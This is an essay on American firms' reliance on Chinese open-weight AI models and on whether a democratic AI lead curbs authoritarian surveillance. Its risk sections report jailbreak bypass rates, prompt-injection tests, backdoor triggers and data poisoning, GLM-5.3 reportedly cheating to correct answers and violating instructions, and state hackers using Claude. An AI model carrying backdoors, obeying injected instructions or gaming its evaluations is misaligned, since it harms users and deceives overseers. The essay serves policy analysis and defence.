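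Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Qwen is one of 13 models behind the company's customer service agent.

Engineers at DoorDash downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese companies. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

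Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, so programmers could have been using a Chinese model without knowing it.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley 2026) reports that companies like Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer. In a July letter to DoorDash, Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar accepted these reasons and added that open models offer "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)). There are few American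 substitutes. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

### What the committees documented and what they inferred

The committees reached five main findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies adopt them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States lacks a competitive alternative.
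- Much of China's apparent progress comes from copying American models, and American firms help supply its training data.
- China gives models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on it, and has begun to charge for some uses.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The evidence for the first two is good, because it comes from the companies themselves. How common the practice is remains less clear. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year, but a download doesn't show that anyone used the model. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of its American traffic. The committees warn that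 such data miss companies that run models on their own machines. The data also miss companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The claim about a strategy of dependence goes further beyond the evidence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This shows that some people in the Chinese government want foreigners to depend on Chinese AI, but not that American companies depend on it. DoorDash said that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

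The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want an American programme to develop open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer its guests. The bill of materials seems the most useful proposal, because a company can't assess a model it doesn't know it has.

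### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare Chinese AI to the telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold in the United States. In 2012 another House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, especially small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front.

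The comparison fairly describes how companies make decisions. A model is worse than an antenna in that people can copy it, rename it and build it into other products until nobody remembers where it came from.

A downloaded model gives its maker much less control than a phone network does. A phone network needs spare parts and software updates for many years, and often engineers from the company that built it. Alibaba's Qwen model would keep running on Airbnb's servers even if the two companies had no further contact. A model is also much cheaper to remove, because no equipment has to be taken down from towers.

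Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes a better version of the comparison, in which China gives away the models and sells the rest of the AI stack. That could describe a country that runs Qwen in Alibaba's cloud on Huawei's chips, but it doesn't describe Airbnb. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer, but the copies companies already have would keep working.

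### Data sent to China

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to the developer, like the Japanese tax authority in the earlier example. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. According to the Lowy Institute, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that Chinese companies have no access to Airbnb's data.

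Model weights are a file of numbers and can't connect to the internet by themselves. The software around them can, if a company gives the model tools such as a web browser or an email account. A cautious company would limit the addresses those tools can reach, whoever made the model.

### Political censorship

Censorship is in a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the censorship. In November 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects and measured the share of Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A buyer who tested only in English would have missed most of the problem.

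The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found a different kind of censorship in May 2026, when it tested four Chinese models and one American model on programming tasks. All four Chinese models refused some tasks that touched on subjects Beijing considers off-limits, most often Taiwanese independence and Hong Kong's democracy movement. The table, based on Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, shows these refusals and what happened to the security of the models' code when the prompt said the user worked for the American government.

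| Model | Refused sensitive tasks | Security flaws when the user works for the US government |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | Some increase |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% | About 130% more |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | No increase; fewest flaws overall |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | Some increase |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | 2% | Fewer |

A slanted answer to a schoolchild's question about Tibet is harder to notice than a refusal. An owner can retrain a model to reduce its bias, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, but has to know which subjects to check. Retraining may not be worth the trouble for an assistant that deals with lost keys and late refunds.

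### Insecure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a study of the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. In one example, the researchers asked for the same program twice. The first version was secure. When they added that the program was for a financial institution based in Tibet, CrowdStrike reported that R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely, and produced code that wasn't valid.

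The headline of FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek could be producing malicious code deliberately. The example is weak evidence for that, because a saboteur would want the program to work so that the customer would install it. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could also unintentionally make it worse at any task that mentions them.

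Booz Allen compared the five models over more than 2,800 trials, which produced about 460,000 lines of code. Its researchers gave the models the same tasks while posing as different users, including an American defence contractor and a Chinese entity. When asked for an internal administration console, Qwen3-Coder produced about 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities for an American government agency as for an unnamed user.

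Booz Allen says it has not shown that anyone inserted the flaws on purpose, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It also sells AI evaluation services. More importantly, it tested only one American model, so the experiment can't show whether American models in general do better or only Claude does. Kimi K2.5 had fewer flaws than Claude, which suggests that a buyer learns more from testing the model itself than from knowing its nationality. This is mildly reassuring for Cursor's customers, since Moonshot also made the base model for Composer 2, though Anysphere's further training could have made its code better or worse.

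The harm to a customer is the same whether or not the flaws are deliberate. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese models can spread vulnerabilities abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Companies can reduce the danger by scanning the code automatically, having engineers review it, and leaving the customer's identity out of the prompt. A quick read is not enough, because Booz Allen found many flaws in code that looked correct.

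### Weak safeguards against misuse

In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when the researchers used a published method of bypassing safeguards. But when they gave it 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on Chrome's software, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

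Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company had added several layers of protection, including systems to screen risky requests. Anthropic, a competitor, then tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The House report cites an estimate that retraining the model for $4,400 could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

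Chinese evaluators have also found problems in Chinese models. In July 2025 the research institute CAICT rated nine of 15 models as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

These safeguards mostly protect other people from the model's user. Qwen might help a stranger write malware, but that does not make it less safe for Airbnb to use. The committees also describe an attack in the autumn of 2026 on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the hacker used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack did not depend on the victims using DeepSeek, and hackers would still have the model if an American company stopped using it. People can also remove the safeguards from American open-weight models. Weak safeguards are therefore a reason to worry about publishing powerful models' weights in any country, but a poor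 reason to tell companies not to use weights that are already public.

A company needs to know whether outsiders can hijack its model. Suppose a guest sends Airbnb's assistant a message with hidden instructions to reveal another guest's address. CAISI simulated attacks like this by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new ones, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than closed American ones.

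A company also needs a model that follows the company's instructions. The AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 sometimes violated instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Backdoors

A developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, and then to write vulnerable code or leak a password. Running the model on domestic servers doesn't remove such a backdoor, because it is part of the weights. Engineers can't find it by reading the weights either, since a modern model has tens of billions of parameters and nobody knows what most of them do.

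Testing finds ordinary faults much better than hidden ones. If a company tries 3,000 typical prompts and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 0.1% of such prompts. At Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day, that could still mean up to about 80 failures daily, but the company would soon notice them and could fix the cause.

A backdoor activates only when the model receives a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 10 billion years to try them all. Testers can guess at likely triggers, which is roughly what CrowdStrike did with Tibet, but a developer who wanted to hide a backdoor would choose a less obvious one. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't include a test for backdoors. Retraining might remove a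 backdoor by accident, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it did.

Someone other than the developer could also tamper with a model. Researchers at Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute showed that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters, according to War on the Rocks. Developers collect much of their data from the internet, so a Russian hacker might be able to plant a backdoor in an American model.

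A Chinese developer also has reasons not to plant a backdoor. It can't withdraw the evidence once it has published the weights, and it could lose customers all over the world after a single discovery. The House committees found that a Chinese military project called for models from four Chinese developers, and that major American companies were also using some of the model families the army wanted. A backdoor in the public version would be in the army's copies too, unless the army got clean ones. But a government might accept those risks for one chance to disable a power grid during a war.

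Testing can't settle whether a model has a backdoor, so the best protection is to limit what a backdoor could do. A model that can only summarise support calls might write a misleading summary, but one that can change a company's software or open a circuit breaker could do far more damage. That is why the committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure makes sense, even if nobody ever finds a backdoor in one.

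### The case for open weights

Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed concerns about Chinese models, saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used" (quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, 2026). According to Slashdot, the heads of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models as a way to save money.

An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a more detailed case for open weights in general. It argues that they let companies control their own data, evaluate models and adapt them to their needs, and avoid depending on one supplier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

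These arguments are strongest on testing. A downloaded file stays the same until its owner changes it, so a company can spend a month examining it and know that the results still apply, whereas the supplier of an online service can change the model overnight. But the right to examine a model protects only companies that exercise that right. DoorDash would have to test 25 model families and retest whenever it adopted new versions, and a smaller company may have nobody who knows how to run the tests.

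The House chairmen agree with much of this, which is why they want American open-weight models. These would give companies the same control without requiring them to trust developers in China. They could still have backdoors, but an American court could at least order the developer to hand over its training records.

### Whether American models would pass

When CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. A buyer in Brazil could apply the same warning to American AI, which is also foreign there.

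American models would do well on most of these tests. They resist hijacking better, and Claude rarely refused Booz Allen's sensitive tasks. But the testers chose questions based on American concerns. A Brazilian ministry would want to know whether an American model writes worse code for the government in Brasília than for the one in Washington, or takes the American side in a trade dispute. It could find out by running similar tests with different prompts.

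Data and backdoors would be harder to deal with. The best American models are closed, so the ministry could not keep a fixed copy to examine and would have to send its requests to a supplier that American authorities can order to hand over data. The supplier could also change how the model treated Brazilian users at any time, without needing a backdoor. American officials recognise this danger when they buy AI themselves. The court that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

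China's leaders appear to have the same fear. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that they are acutely aware that a model can carry its designer's worldview and that its developers might be able to trigger hidden behaviour. Every generative AI service in China needs approval from the country's internet regulator, which has not approved any American frontier model.

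A Brazilian or Japanese buyer can still reasonably trust an American company more than a Chinese one because America's courts and press are freer, but that is a judgement about institutions, which the tests don't prove. A Chinese model run on the buyer's own machines exposes less data than an American model run on someone else's, so the safer choice may differ between a tax office and a power station.

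Buyers outside the United States and China would benefit from testers who work for neither government. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest, though it belongs to an American ally. Until 2026 it had published assessments only of American systems, according to Just Security, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed individually.

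## Whether a democratic lead reduces authoritarian use of AI

Unlike a Brazilian ministry that can test an American model before relying on it, Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no say over the AI that police use to watch them. Dario Amodei and Anthropic want democracies to lead in AI partly because they fear it will make this kind of repression cheaper and harder to end. A lead would help people in Xinjiang only if it kept better AI from the Chinese government or gave other countries a way to change its behavior.

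Chinese police and censors do most of their work with AI they already have, so a future democratic lead can't take those tools away. Newer models matter more for hacking and some military work. Holding a rival back can delay those uses, but racing ahead may give the rival the same abilities sooner.

### Police, courts and prisons

Police in Xinjiang use software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help decide which Uyghurs to watch and arrest. *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), says that early versions wrongly marked some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow the system without question. A more accurate system would have spared some of those people, but it would also have been better at finding the people the government wanted.

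In Shanghai, a system launched in 2019 combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, and estimates how dangerous a suspect is. Prosecutors there have since added language models, including DeepSeek. If the model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. Defence lawyers get no information about how the system works.

AI can speed up convictions in China but can hardly make them more likely, since Chinese courts convicted 99.7% of defendants in 2024 and acquitted only 418 people. Prosecutors in Anhui province reportedly spend 50% to 70% less time reviewing a case with a similar system.

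Some of this is ordinary police work. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) describes a police team that uses hundreds of AI models, some to detect fraud. Local police have advertised DeepSeek-based platforms that track suspects and vehicles. These announcements may be exaggerated, and Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in city surveillance is still at a fairly early stage.

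Better models would not solve all the security services' problems. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) say that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. AI platforms are supposed to give the leadership a clearer view, but Rinaldi and Mei call this a workaround that may create new vulnerabilities.

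A law on ethnic unity that took effect in mid-2026 shows why the government might want more AI anyway. Among other things, it forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. That would be close to the repression without human enforcers that Amodei fears, but the argument is about what enforcement would require, not what police have done so far.

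### Why censors still need people

Chinese law makes internet companies censor their own users, which gives them a commercial reason to automate censorship. AI systems scan posts and delete banned ones within seconds, and Tencent and Baidu sell such systems to smaller companies. Platforms also rank sensitive posts so low that few people see them, and promote posts the Communist Party likes. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes this as a change from blocking information to shaping how people think.

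The rules for language models are unusually specific. Before releasing a model, a developer must test it with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, and must exclude any source of training data that is more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information".

Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies were still hiring human censors and wanted people with "political acumen". Machines fail to detect satire and coded jokes, and they perform poorly in Uyghur and Tibetan. Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for languages with so few speakers, so the state is paying for models that can monitor these languages. Better general models would probably replace many of the remaining human censors, so progress at the frontier could make this form of repression cheaper.

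### Whether facial recognition prevents unrest

Governments buy plenty of technology that doesn't work, so purchases alone don't show that AI helps a ruler stay in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

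Comparing protests in places with more and less police AI would be misleading, because police buy more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative district) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with a lot of police AI might therefore have many protests even if the AI helped prevent them.

The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They predicted each prefecture's unrest from its weather and found that the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras together cut it by half.

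AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves were responsible. But the estimates are fairly imprecise, and the police still chose where to install their systems. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including software for ordinary customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies data, such as footage from street cameras, that they can use to train other products.

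All of this used facial recognition from the 2010s, before ChatGPT existed, when Chinese companies were already among the leaders in the field. A democratic lead in language models would have come too late to prevent it.

### Surveillance AI for export

Chinese companies also sell these systems abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, but the United States had 215.

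China and the United States differed more in their customers. Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI than other countries with similar wealth, distance from China and purchases of other advanced Chinese technology. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years when they had more unrest. They did not buy more in the years before the unrest, which suggests that they were reacting to it.

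Countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest tended to have less free and fair elections afterward, though established democracies showed no clear decline. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought American systems during unrest showed a similar but less certain decline. The economists think governments that want more control tend to both buy the technology and weaken elections, so the purchases may not have caused the decline.

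The results partly support Jeffrey Ding, who doubts that Chinese technology makes a country authoritarian. The buyer's institutions seem to matter more than the seller's nationality. The results also support Anthropic's weaker claim that Chinese exports help governments that are already repressive. One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the difference is in the direction Anthropic would expect.

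### Hacking, spying and weapons

Governments seem to gain more from frontier models when they spy abroad or prepare for war. In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop (2026). Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers used to have over lone criminals. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that the people involved often supervised the AI instead of doing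 the hacking themselves.

Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic found users linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran using Claude for surveillance. In Mali, one consultant to the security authorities built a system for collecting mobile phone data, a job that might once have needed a team of engineers. Mali has no frontier AI industry, so its government got this help from a model built in a democracy.

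Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. It tested, among other abilities, whether models could locate a person from fragments of information. China's army buys commercial models, and Anthropic says the army has used DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

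The table shows roughly how much each use depends on newer models.

| Use | What governments use now | What a better model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces in a crowd | Cameras and software from the 2010s | Little |
| Preparing criminal cases | Police databases and open-weight models | Some speed |
| Censoring posts | Filters, older AI and human reviewers | Fewer reviewers, and better detection of satire |
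| Monitoring small languages | Human reviewers and early specialised models | Possibly a lot |
| Tracking people from scattered clues | Experts and recent models | A lot |
| Hacking foreign networks | Models at or near the frontier | A lot |

### How frontier AI reaches a rival

For the uses in the lower half of the table, it matters how soon a rival can match what American companies build. It can do so in several ways:

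- **Distillation.** A follower trains on a model's answers, often collected through accounts that hide who is asking.
- **Published research.** A paper tells a follower which methods work and spares it many failed experiments. Even without a paper, a new product shows that something is possible.
- **Open weights.** A follower can simply download the model.
- **Theft.** Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets all its abilities at once, though running it still takes chips.
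- **Chips.** A follower can smuggle them in or rent them abroad. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Anthropic.

A rival can also use the leader's product, as the consultant in Mali did. Anthropic says Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own AI research.

Distillation, papers, open weights and theft give a follower something the leader has already made, so the follower gets it sooner if the leader makes it sooner. Chips help a follower regardless of what the leader has discovered.

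### How much distillation explains

Anthropic complained in May about thousands of fraudulent accounts. Its September report accused several Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee say federal investigators also found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks. A former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic called distillation a shortcut that lets Chinese labs avoid investing in their own data.

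This is good evidence that distillation happens, but the number of accounts doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with American models' answers and once without.

Ding is sceptical that Chinese labs depend on large-scale distillation, but his brief reply in ChinAI is mostly about who is complaining. He points out that Anthropic recently settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion, which may make its complaint hypocritical but is irrelevant to how much Chinese labs gain from copying. He also cites an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who warns that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt AI development in America.

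One recent case suggests that distillation can't explain everything. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners five months earlier. Z.ai therefore could not have copied Mythos Preview just by opening accounts, though it could still have learned from other American models, including Claude Fable 5. Limiting access to Mythos Preview did not prevent others from soon gaining its most worrying ability.

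### A race with dates

Suppose the United States would reach some dangerous capability in January 2029 and China would reach it in September 2029. That eight-month lag is at the long end of the estimates made during 2026. Now suppose that American companies race and reach the capability in January 2028 instead.

If China stays 8 months behind, it also gets the capability a year earlier, in September 2028. To avoid speeding China up, the United States would have to extend its lead from 8 months to 20.

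The result depends on *d*, the share of the American speed-up that passes to China, through copying or in other ways. If racing brings the American date forward by *a* months (here, 12), China's date comes forward by *d* × *a* months, and its lag grows by (1 − *d*) × *a* months.

| Share passed to China (*d*) | China reaches the capability | China's lag | Effect of the race on China's date |
|---|---|---|---|
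| 0 | September 2029 | 20 months | None |
| 0.5 | March 2029 | 14 months | 6 months earlier |
| 1 | September 2028 | 8 months | 12 months earlier |

In its argument for an American slowdown, the AI Futures Project assumed that each month of delay in America would delay China by half a month. The middle row applies the same ratio to a race, so each month America gains would speed China up by half a month. The share could exceed 1 if an American leap persuaded the Chinese government to pool the country's chips and start racing too.

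In this example, faster American progress at best leaves China's date unchanged. Only measures that slow China directly can delay it, such as chip controls, better security at American labs and action against distillation.

Anthropic favours those measures and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. If American companies also race and reach the capability in January 2028, a 12-month lead would mean that China still gets it in January 2029, eight months sooner than with no race and no new restrictions. With a 24-month lead, China would get it in January 2030, four months later than with no race and no new restrictions. If the same restrictions produced a 24-month lead without the race, China would get it in January 2031.

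The case for restricting China's access to chips is separate from the case for building AI as fast as possible at home, though people often make them together. Amodei at least recognises the difference, since he proposes slowing down by no more than the American lead allows.

The example doesn't apply if China would reach the capability in September 2029 whatever Americans did. In that case, an American delay of more than eight months would let China get there first. Americans therefore have less reason to race if Chinese developers owe most of their progress to distilling American models than if they owe little to American work. Anthropic's warnings about copying are a good argument for stopping it, but they weaken the argument for speed.

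### What a lead can do

A lead can reduce harm even if it makes the rival's AI arrive sooner. Defenders can use the eight months between January and September 2028 to fix software that attackers will later be able to break. These fixes would protect banks and power companies, and would stop some attempts to hack exiled dissidents' phones. They would not affect domestic surveillance, such as the cameras outside a mosque in Xinjiang.

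A lead also forces some repressive governments to depend on companies that can refuse them. Anthropic could see what the Malian consultant was doing and stop it, which nobody could have done if he had run a downloaded model on his own computer. But companies often detect misuse late. The Chinese hackers had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic noticed them. The advantage also disappears once an open-weight model is good enough for the job.

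Bargaining over authoritarian uses of AI is harder. Anthropic hopes that a large lead would give the United States influence over China, but the commitments the two countries announced in 2026 concerned accidents and military decisions, not censorship or policing. China's leaders consider political control essential to staying in power, so they would presumably demand very large concessions for giving any of it up. An American government mainly interested in selling chips might not raise the issue.

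Finally, a lead could give other countries a better product than China's. A student in Laos with an American chatbot could ask about the Tiananmen Square massacre and get a proper answer. But if the Laotian police want to identify protesters, an American facial-recognition system would suit them just as well as a Chinese one. A rival product would reduce repression only if the seller refused some uses. Of the 23 American companies in the trade data, only three had published a policy against selling surveillance AI to certain customers. IBM's policy depended on the type of government, Microsoft's ruled out police departments, and Google's ruled out all governments.

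### Narrower ways to reduce repression

Democracies could restrict their own exports of surveillance AI without leading at the frontier. The trade data cover 52 autocracies and weak democracies among the world's 100 largest economies. On average, each had made 8.5 deals, including 2.2 with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. The other 5.5, nearly two-thirds, were with sellers from other countries, including Germany and Israel. Democracies could therefore affect a large part of this trade if they agreed on common rules.

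The figures count deals of all kinds, some of them harmless, and stop in 2021. Chinese companies would also take over some of the business that others refused. But governments buy more of this technology during protests, so even a rule that only suspended sales to police during unrest would deny it to them when they most wanted it. The Brookings version of *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* argues that governments should regulate this trade like trade in other products with "global externalities", meaning harm to people outside the sale.

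Democracies could also stop buying from companies that sell facial recognition to the Chinese police. Police contracts help these companies develop commercial products and start exporting, so losing foreign customers would make working for the police less profitable. The effect would be small for a company that sells mostly in China.

AI companies can act faster than governments. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises recommendations from three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying. They want AI companies to disclose such cases, notify the people targeted, get better at detecting and refusing surveillance work, and preserve evidence. A warning could greatly help a dissident abroad who doesn't know that a government is tracking her. All the cases they discuss come from Anthropic, so other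 companies' models may have helped governments in ways nobody has reported.

Support for anti-censorship tools would help people inside authoritarian countries more directly. These tools disguise users' internet traffic so they can reach blocked websites, including foreign chatbots. They help only people who know about them and are willing to risk using them, and governments keep finding new ways to block them. But paying engineers to keep the tools working costs far less than a frontier data centre.
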